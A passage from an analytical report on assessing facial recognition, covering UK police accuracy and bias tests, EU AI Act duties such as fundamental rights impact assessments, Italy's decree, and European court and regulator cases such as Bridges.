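Essex Police began using live facial recognition in August 2024. When it chose its software, Britain had no agreed standard or compulsory test, so each force had to ask its supplier for evidence (Jennings, 2026, *Equality impact assessment*). Corsight, the force's supplier, provided results from 2022 tests by two US government bodies. In the NIST test, the software wrongly matched two different Black women about once in 909 comparisons and two different white women once in 2,000, which was then the smallest gap between groups for any algorithm tested. But the test compared pairs of photographs,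 which is a different task from checking a moving face against 2,000 photographs, and it used an earlier version of the software.

In an earlier assessment, Essex Police had planned to set the software at "0.6 or above" to treat ethnic groups equally. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that campaigners at Big Brother Watch traced this figure to a test of another company's product. Each product has its own scale, so a setting from one cannot be assumed to suit another. Detective Superintendent Jennings also authorises the deployments, so here too the operator assessed its own system.

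### A face has no off switch

The strongest safeguard in the RFID Recommendation was deactivating tags at the till. Passers-by have no equivalent for facial recognition. During a trial at London stations, British Transport Police offered other routes to people who did not want to enter the scanned area, according to Briefly's *Police start facial recognition trial at stations*. This gave people some choice, but a commuter with a train to catch may not have time for the detour, and there would be no choice if every entrance had a camera.

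The remaining safeguards therefore depend on the operator. British Transport Police said it would immediately delete images of people who were not on the watchlist, which greatly reduces the risk of later tracking if the force does it. Police inspectors reported in November 2026 that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Someone tracked by appearance has slightly more control because they can leave a coat at home, but hair and build are harder to change.

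A shortage of readers acted as a "natural" control on RFID, but cameras have no equivalent limit. Veritone Track can search recordings from security cameras, police body cameras, drones and social media, and a later update added the ability to follow vehicles by make and model, according to Biometric Update's *Veritone Track updated to include AI-assisted vehicle tracking at scale*. A city could approve cameras for watching traffic and, several years later, acquire a system that uses them to follow people, without any change to the cameras themselves.

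### An exact number and a probable match

An RFID tag sends an exact number, so a reader will hardly ever mistake one coat for another, though it may miss a tag. Someone other than the coat's owner may also be wearing it. Facial recognition software scores how alike two faces are and raises an alert if the score reaches a threshold that the operator has set. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more of the people the police are looking for.

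Even with a low error rate, most alerts can be wrong, because very few passers-by are on the watchlist. To use invented numbers, suppose 50,000 people walk past a camera, 10 of them are on the watchlist, and the system detects 9 of those 10.

| | One false alert per 1,000 people | One false alert per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 9 | 9 |
| False alerts | About 50 | About 5 |
| Share of alerts that are right | About 15% | About 64% |

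A supplier could truthfully say that the first system is wrong about only 0.1% of passers-by, even though about 85% of the people it flagged would be misidentified. The 0.1% error rate is roughly the limit in British police guidance, which suggests keeping false alerts below 1 in 1,000 in most operations.

Police forces report much better figures from street deployments. By February 2026, Essex Police had scanned 2,586,230 faces and recorded 350 correct alerts and 4 false ones, so about 99% of its alerts were right. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports 12 false alerts among more than three million faces in a year.

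But a low rate of false alerts doesn't guarantee that any given alert is right. The station trial had scanned over 330,000 faces by June 2026 and produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). One alert is too few to judge the software by. The police could not tell from their records whether the cameras had missed people on the watchlist or none had walked past.

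### What the tests found

To measure how many people a system misses, testers have to send people they know are on the watchlist past the cameras. Two teams did this with the Essex software at the force's threshold of 55 and got very different results.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video that police had recorded in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022, in which 401 volunteers each walked past the cameras about ten times. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, ran the software on the video with a watchlist containing the volunteers' photographs and about 180,000 custody photographs. The software detected the volunteers 89% of the time. To measure false alerts, the laboratory removed the volunteers' photographs from the watchlist and ran the video again. From this second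 run, it estimated one false alert per 5,700 people for a watchlist of 18,000 photographs, and one per 57,000 for a watchlist of 1,800.

University of Cambridge researchers sent 188 actors past police vans during real deployments in Chelmsford, and the software detected only 50.7% of those on the watchlist. The laboratory's detection rate was higher, probably in part because its volunteers walked on bright days and were told not to look down at their phones as they approached. Even in those conditions, the rate varied from 84% to 93% between days and places. The Cambridge figure is the better guide to how the software performs on a street in Essex, but the laboratory's method is better for comparing products because it can run each of them on the same video.

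If the system in the illustration detected 5 of the 10 people instead of 9, only about 9% of its alerts would be correct at the higher error rate, and half would be correct at the lower one.

Essex Police recorded far fewer false alerts than the laboratory's results imply. For a watchlist of about 2,000 photographs, the force's average, those results imply roughly one false alert per 51,000 people, or about 50 in 2.6 million faces. The force recorded four. The software may have done better on the street, since the laboratory's estimate rests on just seven false alerts involving three volunteers. The two watchlists also contained different people. But Jennings describes the first false alert as one that led officers to approach the wrong person. If the force did not count alerts that an operator dismissed on the screen, its figure measures the whole procedure and not the software alone. Both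 measures are useful, but an assessment should state which one it gives.

### Who gets the false alerts?

The National Physical Laboratory found that false alerts were more common for some groups than others at thresholds of 50 and below. At 40, with the largest watchlist, the software wrongly matched Black women on 10.24% of their walks and white women on 0.24%. At 55, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference and judged the software equitable, but noted that there were too few false alerts to reveal a difference. All three volunteers with those false alerts were Black or Asian.

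The size of the watchlist can change the verdict even if nobody touches the threshold. These are the laboratory's estimates for Black women, the group with the most false alerts, converted here into odds:

| Watchlist | Threshold 50 | Threshold 45 | Threshold 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18,000 photographs | 1 in 375 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 98 |
| 1,800 photographs | 1 in 3,700 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 980 |

The laboratory considered the software equitable at settings of 50 and 45 with the smaller watchlist, because every group's false alert rate stayed within the police guideline of 1 in 1,000. It did not consider the software equitable at those settings with the larger watchlist. The estimates are rough, since only ten volunteers had any false alerts at 50, but a force that assessed its system with 1,800 photographs could not safely assume the same result with 18,000.

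In *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), Essex Police told the public that neither study had found evidence of disproportionate false identification. This is too reassuring. Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that the Cambridge researchers recorded only six false matches, but that four involved Black people, who made up a quarter of the sample. The researchers thought this "unlikely to be due to chance alone".

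The Met faced a similar question when eight of its ten false alerts in one year involved Black people. It replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant, as the BBC reported in *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Ten is a small sample, but even if half of all the people scanned had been Black, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten only about one time in 18. Whether the Met was right depends on what share of the people scanned were Black, which it would have to measure or estimate.

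The Cambridge study also found that if 100 Black and 100 white people on the watchlist had walked past, the software would have correctly matched about ten more of the Black people. A Black person and a white person wanted for the same offence would then run different risks of arrest, even though police might regard any correct match as a success. The laboratory found a gap in the same direction, with 94% of Black men detected and 86% of white men, but it was not statistically significant. More Black volunteers had attended on the day with the best detection rate, which accounts for some of the gap.

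The largest differences appeared in retrospective searches of the Police National Database. At a lower setting, the software returned false matches for 0.04% of white subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the software dated from 2020 and that its maker had since released several newer versions.

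Police officials learned of the bias in September 2024. The data protection regulator heard about it only in late November 2025, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police, according to the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The Home Office has since bought a replacement that showed no significant difference between groups at certain settings in the laboratory's tests. The bias was therefore avoidable, but avoiding it required someone to measure it and be willing to act on the result.

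### Assessing something that keeps changing

An RFID assessment went out of date mainly because of changes outside the system, such as new readers run by others, whereas the operator and supplier of a facial recognition system change the system itself.

Essex Police draws up a new facial recognition watchlist for every deployment. After its first false alert, in October 2024, the force found that someone had uploaded a thumbnail picture, and Corsight reconfigured the software to reject such images. In August 2025 the system wrongly accepted another tiny image and produced another false alert. Two more false alerts followed within eight days. One involved a good-quality profile picture of a missing child and scored 75, far above the threshold. The force stopped using the system and, with Corsight, raised the minimum face size for both the watchlist and the live video.

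Corsight also altered the algorithm after the Cambridge study to reduce the difference in correct matches. It apparently made the change after the laboratory's tests in May 2025, so perhaps neither published study describes the version now in use. Essex resumed deployments in April 2026 and scanned 353,000 faces without a false match, according to a company announcement reported in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. This result is encouraging about false alerts, but it does not show how many people the new version misses or whether it still detects some groups more often than others.

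Thresholds can also change under pressure. Biometric Update's *London police facial recognition expansion casts wide net* reports that forces complained of getting too few leads after police chiefs raised the threshold for the national database to reduce bias. The RFID Framework called for a new assessment when the purpose changed or controls became weaker. Lowering a threshold could count as weakening a control, but expanding a watchlist from 1,800 to 18,000 photographs might not require a new assessment, because the purpose and equipment would stay the same.

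### When the operator can arrest people

A shop that misused an RFID tag could profile a customer or send her unwanted advertising, whereas a wrong facial recognition match can lead to an arrest. Wilding and Booth report that British police arrested a man for a burglary in a city 100 miles away that he had never visited, after retrospective facial recognition software wrongly matched him with someone else of South Asian heritage. The United States had at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition by March 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. One of the people detained was eight months pregnant, although footage showed that the suspect was not.

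Forces answer that an officer checks every match before anyone acts on it. This is a real safeguard, but it depends on the officer. The inspectors who reported in November 2026 found that some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead and needed other evidence to support it. Live alerts leave little time for checking, which the AI Act gives as one reason for treating live police use as especially intrusive (European Commission, *Recital 32*). The Act also warns that a feeling of constant surveillance could discourage people from joining demonstrations. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) argues that retrospective searches may have the same effect, since people may fear that police will identify them months after an event. Perfect accuracy would not remove this deterrent effect and might strengthen it.

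The possible benefits are also larger than those of counting coats quickly. The Croydon pilot led to more than 170 arrests, some for kidnap and rape. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* adds that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the same period a year earlier. The arrests are good evidence that the system finds wanted people. The fall in crime is weaker evidence of a benefit, because crime might have fallen anyway, and Big Brother Watch noted that the Cambridge research found no noticeable effect on crime in Essex.

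Private operators can do serious harm too. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for shoplifters, and its staff confronted innocent customers and searched an 11-year-old girl. Regulators banned the company from using the technology in its shops for five years.

### What an assessment has to measure

An RFID operator could rate its risks low, medium or high using little more than a description of the system. For facial recognition, such a rating means little without figures for the following:

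- **Missed people:** the share of people on the watchlist whom the system detects, tested with volunteers at the kind of site and in the kind of light where the operator will use it.
- **False alerts:** the number per 10,000 people scanned, at the planned threshold and watchlist size, including alerts that staff dismiss on the screen.
- **Correct alerts as a share of all alerts:** this requires an estimate of how many people on the watchlist are likely to walk past.
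- **Differences between groups:** both error rates by ethnicity, sex and age, with the number of people and errors behind each percentage. If the test was too small to detect a difference, the operator should not report that there is none.
- **Human checks:** how many wrong matches staff catch, and how many lead to a stop, a search or an arrest.

The operator should record the software version, threshold, minimum image quality and maximum watchlist size for which the figures hold, and repeat the relevant tests before going outside those limits. An operator using software such as Track should do the same, recording whatever settings and descriptions it uses in place of a threshold and watchlist, because the software could confuse two people wearing the same coat.

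A small police force or a shop could not easily repeat the laboratory's work with 401 volunteers and 180,000 photographs. It could use an independent laboratory's results for the same version of the software and add a smaller test on its own street. But a small test can miss false matches that a larger one would find. In July 2024, Essex Police tested the software on its own officers and recorded no false matches at a threshold of 45. The National Physical Laboratory later recorded 48 false matches at that threshold, with a far larger watchlist.

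## What must be assessed under EU law before an AI system identifies people in public?

Since February 2025, police in the EU have had to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before using live facial recognition in public. They also need a national law that allows it and outside approval for each use. The rules for searching recorded video, and for shops and other private operators, are weaker and mostly start on 2 December 2027. Few private operators will have to complete a FRIA, but data protection law already requires most of them to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA).

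These rules come from the AI Act, which divides duties between the provider, who develops or supplies a system, and the deployer, who uses it. When a police force buys facial recognition software, the software company is the provider and the force is the deployer.

### Live identification by police

Article 5 of the Act bans police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. Police may use it where strictly necessary to:

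- search for missing people, or for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- find or identify someone suspected of a serious crime on a list in the Act, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

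Ordinary theft and burglary are not on the list. A British police van with 2,000 wanted people on its watchlist could not operate the same way in the EU unless each person fitted an exception.

Police who have a case within an exception must still meet five conditions:

1. Their country has passed a law with detailed rules on live identification.
2. They have completed a FRIA.
3. They have registered the system in an EU database. In an urgent case they can start first and register without undue delay.
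4. A judge or an independent authority has approved this particular use. In an urgent case they can start first, but they must apply within 24 hours. If the answer is no, they must stop at once and delete the data and the results.
5. They notify the data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act, of each use.

The approval is the strongest of these safeguards. The judge must be satisfied, on objective evidence, that the use is necessary and proportionate, and must limit it to the time, place and people that the case requires. The FRIA only has to exist, since the Act does not require the judge to read it, and one FRIA can cover many similar deployments. Live police identification therefore comes closer to a permit system than anything in the RFID Recommendation or the GDPR's general rules, but approval depends mainly on the facts of the case rather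 than on the FRIA.

The more sensible reading of Article 5 is that police must already carry out a FRIA, using the contents listed in Article 27, although Article 27 will not apply until December 2027. Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025 and requires a FRIA "as provided for in Article 27". A police force would gain little by arguing that it cannot owe an assessment under an article that is not yet in effect. Article 5 allows approval only if the force has completed the FRIA, so if no FRIA could be completed yet, no force could get approval.

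An operator that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, but each country decides whether its public bodies can be fined.

### Italy's law

A government may pass a law that allows all, some or none of the three exceptions, and that law may be stricter than the Act. The government must notify the European Commission of its rules within 30 days of adopting them. Italy had such a law by late 2026, and other countries may have one too.

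The Italian government sent parliament a draft decree on 24 June 2026. The draft, printed in the Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), covered police use of AI and criminal and civil liability. It divided the governing parties and angered the opposition. In late July a Commission spokesperson said that the AI Act prohibits facial recognition in publicly accessible spaces, and that the Commission did not want AI to monitor people's daily movements. Cinelli (2026) reported in *IA, riconoscimento facciale, la Camera* that a committee of the lower house then recommended that the "competent magistrate" should authorise live use, after opposition members had left the meeting.

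The cabinet approved an amended decree on 4 August. According to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026), the government kept its basic approach to facial recognition but added checks by both a prosecutor and a judge, ruled out a permanent biometric archive and gave the data protection authority a stronger role. Police must delete images after seven days, according to il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026).

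Italy had switched on real-time facial recognition by 1 October (McConvey, 2026, *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition*). The safeguards that changed during the summer concerned who approves a search and how long police keep the images. The dispute was public because the decree was a law and had to go through parliament. A fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) does not go through parliament, and the AI Act gives Italians no right to see the one their police should have completed.

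### Recorded video and private operators

The Act classes other remote biometric identification as high-risk, so operators may use it if they meet certain requirements and no other law forbids it. This category includes police searches of recorded video, and both live and retrospective use by shops, stadiums and other private operators. It excludes systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as passport gates.

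Identification is retrospective rather than live if there is a "significant delay" between filming people and identifying them. The Act does not define how long that delay must be, so a police force that waited an hour before running the faces through its software could argue that the ban did not apply.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment under Article 43, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as training data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. A provider of facial recognition can do the check itself only if it has fully applied official European standards or specifications. Otherwise an outside body must do it, and for police systems that body is the market surveillance authority. Outside certification was optional for RFID.

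To guard against wrongful stops, the provider must design the system so that nobody acts on a match until two trained people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities from this rule where it would be disproportionate, even though their mistakes can lead to arrests.

A conformity assessment mainly covers the product rather than the place where it will be used. The provider must state how accurate the system is, but that figure may come from much easier conditions than the deployer's, as the National Physical Laboratory's detection rate for the Essex software did. Even after a sound assessment, a police force could still not know how many people the system will miss on its own streets.

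Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, have trained people oversee the system, watch for problems and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Police who search recordings for a suspect or a convicted person must also get approval from a judge or an administrative authority, beforehand or within 48 hours.

But police need no approval for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" based on verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. This exemption seems to cover the most common kind of search, in which an investigator has a picture of a burglar and wants a name. A search of this kind led to the mistaken burglary arrest in Britain. The Act does forbid police to search recordings in an untargeted way, with no link to a crime, the threat of a crime or a missing person. It also forbids them to take a decision that harms someone legally based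 on a match alone.

### What goes into a FRIA

Public bodies must complete a FRIA before they first use a high-risk identification system, and so must private companies that provide public services. According to Future of Life Institute's *Article 27*, an annotated copy of the amended text, the assessment consists of:

- how the deployer will use the system, in line with the provider's intended purpose
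- how long and how often it will use the system
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups, taking into account the provider's information
- how people will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including who is responsible and how people can complain.

The FRIA's list is usefully broader than a DPIA because it starts from the people affected rather than the processing of their data. A DPIA also has to consider people's rights in general, but operators can easily end up writing about passwords and retention periods instead. For a FRIA, a police force would have to consider, for instance, whether cameras near a demonstration would discourage some groups from attending.

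In other ways Article 27 requires less. The deployer does not have to show that it needs the system or that it considered a less intrusive one, though both are part of a GDPR assessment or close to it. Nor does it have to test the system on its own site or consult the people affected. It can rely on the provider's figures, and in similar cases it can reuse an earlier FRIA or the provider's existing one. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises the article's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards, and calls for the public to take an active part in the assessments.

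The deployer must update the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) if it "considers" that something in the assessment has changed. Facial recognition systems change constantly, so the deployer often has to make this judgement. For example, a police force that greatly expands its watchlist decides for itself whether the assessment is out of date.

### Who receives it

The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority on a standard form. For police systems, this authority is normally the data protection authority or a body with the same independence. The deployer may be exempt from this step if, for exceptional reasons such as public security, the authority has allowed the system to be used without a conformity assessment.

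The RFID Recommendation called for operators to routinely give their assessments to the authority six weeks before launch. The GDPR dropped routine delivery, and the AI Act restores it for deployers that must carry out a FRIA. But the Act sets no minimum period between delivery and launch and does not require the authority to reply, so the deployer does not have to wait.

An authority that objects to the form has to use its general powers. It can demand documents, investigate the system and order changes or withdrawal if the system endangers fundamental rights, even if the system meets all the Act's requirements. Other public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality body, can obtain the documents through the market surveillance authority when they need them for their work. A FRIA gives an authority an early reason to use its powers, but how often it does so will depend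 on its staff.

The Act sets a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for a list of breaches, including a deployer's breach of Article 26. The list omits Article 27, which requires the FRIA, so each country must decide what happens to a deployer that skips it. The GDPR, by contrast, sets a maximum fine for skipping a DPIA.

Public authorities must also register their use of a high-risk system under Article 49 and include summaries of the FRIA's findings and any DPIA. Most of these entries will be open to the public. If a public hospital used facial recognition at its entrance, visitors could look up the main risks the hospital had identified, which the GDPR does not entitle them to do.

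Police, border and asylum authorities register in a closed section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see, and their entries omit the summaries. Secrecy makes sense for a watchlist or the location of a hidden camera, but a summary could leave those out and still include the risks a force had found. The public will get an annual Commission report with combined figures on live police identification.

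### The template, and who is ready to use it

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the Act, has to produce the standard form. The form is still a draft, which the Commission published on 16 November 2026, with comments open until 15 January 2027. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* also invites deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems. Once the form is final, deployers will have to use it, and an online version will guide them through the questions.

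Many of them could benefit from the guidance. For *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed providers, deployers and experts in several fields, including policing. It found that many organisations did not know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically. Those that did assess risks tended to focus on data protection and, to some extent, discrimination, and thought less about other rights. The interviews don't measure how common this is, but participants in the RFID workshops had similar blind spots. The agency also contributed to the draft template.

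A 2026 amendment may strengthen the habit. Originally, a FRIA was to "complement" a DPIA that already met some of the same requirements. Deployers may now refer to the relevant sections of the DPIA or copy them into the FRIA. This avoids duplicate work, but it also makes it easy to fill a fundamental rights assessment with text about data protection. The permission covers only requirements that the DPIA already meets, so a police force that copied its section on data security would still have to assess the effect on demonstrations, and someone at the authority would have to notice if it didn't.

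### A delay of sixteen months

The same amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems. For remote biometric identification, the new date is 2 December 2027. The amendment, also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties were due to start. It is separate from the proposal on data law, which is still under negotiation.

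The legislature explained that the technical standards for high-risk AI were late, as the RFID standards had been, and that the national bodies meant to supervise the Act and check products were late too. This had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The delay is a fair reason to postpone the provider's conformity assessment, which relies on the standards, but a weaker one to postpone the FRIA. A police force does not need a European standard to write down whom its cameras will affect, and forces that want to use live identification already have to do so.

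The amendment did not postpone the articles on conformity assessment and registration. This makes little practical difference for most systems, because the rules that class a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

Systems already in use by then get longer, or escape. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the rules, which work out as follows:

| Identification system | When the high-risk duties apply |
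|---|---|
| First sold or put into use from 2 December 2027 | From the start |
| Older system intended for public authorities | When its design changes significantly, and by 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Older system for private operators | Only if its design changes significantly |

The RFID Framework exempted existing systems in much the same way and set no final deadline for anyone. The AI Act improves on this by setting one for public authorities, but it sets none for private operators, which gives a shop considering facial recognition a reason to install it before December 2027.

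How long private systems stay exempt will depend largely on what counts as a significant change in design. Suppliers update facial recognition software often, so few systems will stay exempt for long if a change to the algorithm like Corsight's counts. If only a complete redesign counts, a shop could keep its exemption for many years.

None of this affects DPIAs or the ban in Article 5, which applies to both old and new systems. But a police force that starts searching recorded video with new software in early 2027 may not have to complete a FRIA until August 2030.

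### A police van, a supermarket and a crowd counter

Suppose three operators in an EU country each install a new system in 2028. Police want to park a van with live facial recognition outside a railway station to look for a man suspected of armed robbery. A supermarket wants its cameras to recognise people it has banned for shoplifting. A city wants software that counts the people in its main square and warns of dangerous crowding.

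| | Police van | Supermarket | Crowd counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPIA | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Provider's conformity assessment | Yes | Yes | No |
| FRIA | Yes | No | No |
| Registration by the deployer | Yes, closed to the public | No | No |
| Approval of each use | Yes | No | No |

The police can do this only if their country has passed a law allowing it. They must tell the judge whom they are looking for, where and for how long. They cannot add 300 people wanted for shoplifting to the watchlist while the van is there. If the man does not appear and they search the station's recordings the following week, the rules for retrospective use apply, and they must ask for approval within 48 hours of starting the search.

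The supermarket faces the fewest outside checks of any operator that identifies people by their faces. The ban in Article 5 covers only law enforcement, which includes work that a private company does on behalf of the police but not a shop's own security. A supermarket does not provide a public service in the sense of Article 27, so it does not have to carry out a FRIA. The main obstacle is the GDPR, which prohibits using biometric data to identify people unless a specific exception applies, such as explicit consent. People the shop has banned are unlikely to consent, and the other customers would have to consent too, since the cameras scan everyone. Many such systems would therefore be unlawful regardless of the DPIA's findings. But the supermarket has to show its DPIA to an authority only if the supermarket itself decides that a high risk remains, and the harm can be serious, as it was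 for customers of Rite Aid.

Exempting the supermarket from the assessment seems hard to justify when a public library with the same cameras would have to do one. A false accusation of theft harms a shop's customer as much as a library's visitor, even if the legislature wanted to spare private companies the work.

The crowd counter does not identify anyone, so the Act does not class it as high-risk. If the footage shows recognisable people, the city will probably need a DPIA, because it is monitoring a public place on a large scale. If the city later decides to use the software to look for particular faces, that change of purpose would make the system high-risk and make the city its provider, responsible for the conformity assessment as well as the FRIA. The original supplier would normally have to help with documents and technical access, but the 2026 amendment exempts it if it has clearly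 stated in advance that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system.

### Tracking that the Act does not cover

The Act's strictest rules depend on whether a system uses biometrics, meaning physical or behavioural features such as a face, body shape or gait. Coats and number plates are not biometric features, so software that follows a woman across a city by her red coat and shoulder bag is not remote biometric identification, even if it records every place she visits. Police use of it might still be high-risk for another reason, such as profiling suspects, but a shopping centre could use it without a conformity assessment or a FRIA.

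Gait is harder to classify. It is a biometric feature, but the AI Act defines identification as establishing who someone is by comparing their features with those in a database. Software that recognises the same walk on two cameras but never connects it with a name may not meet that definition. If the regulators' answer to the similar argument about the number in the coat also applies here, the software processes personal data and a DPIA may well be necessary. The AI Act adds protection mainly when the operator wants to know who the person is.

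A larger gap concerns the security services. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the GDPR does not cover national security either. If an intelligence agency scanned the faces in a city square, neither law would require a DPIA, a FRIA or a judge's approval, though national law and the European Convention on Human Rights would still apply. If the agency then used the system to look for an ordinary criminal suspect, the Act would apply to that search, but an outsider would be unlikely to find out about it.

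## What happened in Europe when assessments of facial recognition were compulsory?

In the best-known European cases, most operators of facial recognition wrote an assessment or something like one, and a court or data protection authority later found it inadequate. By then the cameras had been running for between three weeks and several years. A legal duty seems to have dealt with the main failure of the RFID Recommendation, at least among operators whose systems attracted attention, but it did not ensure that the assessments were adequate. In France and Spain, authorities have also objected to projects before launch, and at least one of those projects never started.

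### Two schools that wanted to recognise their pupils

In autumn 2018, a secondary school in Skellefteå, northern Sweden, used facial recognition instead of a roll call to record the attendance of 22 students. The trial lasted three weeks, according to The Next Web's *Facial recognition in schools leads to Sweden's first GDPR fine* (2019).

The school board had considered the risks beforehand and decided that the risk to students was not high, because it believed that its security was good and that consent and the public interest gave it a legal basis. It therefore did not carry out a DPIA, as IAPP's *How to interpret Sweden's first GDPR fine on facial recognition in school* explains, or consult the data protection authority.

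The authority disagreed in August 2019 and fined the municipality 200,000 kronor, about €20,000, out of a possible 10 million kronor. The consent was invalid because of the "clear imbalance" between a school and its students, according to the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection's *Facial recognition in school renders Sweden's first GDPR fine*. The board had rated the risk as low because of its legal mistake about consent, and because of that rating it skipped both the DPIA and the consultation at which someone might have pointed out the mistake.

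The board appealed with the support of Sweden's association of local authorities. Computer Weekly's *Sweden's first GDPR fine sets regulatory tone* reports the association's argument that people have to test digital technologies to find their limits, and that a school should not be fined for doing so. The association had a point, since a trial with 22 students does less harm than a mistake across a whole city. But a DPIA for 22 students would also have been short, and the board would have had to explain in it why a teacher with a list of names was not enough.

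At about the same time, the regional government of Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur in southern France planned to trial facial recognition gates at two secondary schools, one in Nice and one in Marseille. It sent its impact assessment to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, beforehand. In October 2019 the CNIL concluded that the gates were disproportionate, because staff could control who entered by less intrusive means such as badges. The trial did not go ahead, and in February 2020 a court in Marseille annulled the region's decision.

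This is the clearest European example of an assessment leading to a project's end before launch. However, the region's own assessment had supported the gates, and the project ran into problems only when someone outside the region read the assessment.

### South Wales Police and Edward Bridges

South Wales Police led Britain's trials of live facial recognition. It used the system about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019, mostly at large public events, and may have scanned around 500,000 faces, according to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). Cameras on police vehicles or poles filmed passers-by, and the system compared their faces with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people, immediately deleting any faces that did not match.

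Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said he walked within ten feet of a police facial recognition van in a Cardiff shopping street on 21 December 2017 and saw no sign until he was close to it. The watchlists that day contained 919 people, including, in effect, everyone suspected of a crime in the force's area. The system produced ten possible matches, two of them wrong, and police made two arrests. Bridges said the cameras also filmed him outside a defence exhibition the following March. Supported by the campaign group Liberty, he challenged both deployments and the force's continuing use of the system.

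He lost in the lower court in 2019. The judges thought the force's DPIA "just about passed muster", as the barristers' blog Panopticon put it in *Key points from the Bridges facial recognition appeal*. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal reversed that decision on three of his five grounds.

### Why the court rejected the assessment

The judges began with the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, rather than with the DPIA. Police may interfere with that right only "in accordance with the law", which requires rules that limit what individual officers can decide. A force's own published policies can count as such rules, so the judges checked whether South Wales Police's documents limited whom officers could put on a watchlist and where they could use the cameras.

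The court found hardly any limits on who could be put on the watchlist or where the force could use the system. An early privacy assessment allowed the force to include wanted people, vulnerable people and "other persons where intelligence is required". The court said that this last category could cover anyone of interest to the police. The later DPIA left the category out, so the force's documents were inconsistent about who could be on the list. On location, the DPIA said only that the force had used the system at all types of event, from concerts and sports matches to indoor arenas, which set no limit on future use. The force could, for example, have required reasonable grounds to think that people on the watchlist would be at a location.

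Because officers had too much discretion, the interference with Bridges's private life was not in accordance with the law. The court then considered the DPIA. The British act that implemented the Law Enforcement Directive requires a police DPIA to assess the risks to people's rights and set out measures to address them.

Bridges and the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, complained that the document ignored passers-by who were not on any watchlist, overlooked freedom of assembly and expression, and failed to deal with false matches or racial bias. The Commissioner also thought it focused more on how the system worked than on privacy.

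The judges considered some of this unfair. The force had acknowledged in the DPIA that facial recognition might intrude on privacy and that Article 8 was relevant, and had said openly that it intended to process as many people as possible. Its mistake was to conclude that its use of the system would be lawful. The judges had found two unlawful gaps in the rules, and the "inevitable consequence" was that the force had neither properly assessed the resulting risks nor proposed measures to deal with them.

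This passage of the judgment is only two short paragraphs long, but it matters for every later assessment. A police force cannot defend a DPIA merely by showing that it filled in every section and took the subject seriously, because a court can also examine whether the conclusion was right in law.

The ruling is also narrow. The DPIA was defective because the force's policies were defective. The judges did not decide whether omitting demonstrations, false matches or bias would have made it unlawful on its own, because those points fell outside the ground of appeal. If the force had written tighter rules for its watchlists and locations, the same document might have been lawful despite those omissions. A conscientious author could also easily have made the same legal mistake, since two judges in the lower court had agreed with the force. *Bridges* therefore requires a police force's assessment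 to be legally correct but gives little guidance on how thorough it must be.

The court rejected Bridges's argument that proportionality required weighing the effect on everyone the cameras had scanned. The judges said that the effect on each person was negligible and that adding people up was "not a question of simple multiplication". An operator should not copy this reasoning into a DPIA, because the judges relied partly on Bridges having framed his case as a complaint about what two deployments had done to him. They accepted that it may be right to consider everyone affected when someone challenges a general policy, which is what a DPIA written before launch usually concerns.

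### The duty to find out about bias

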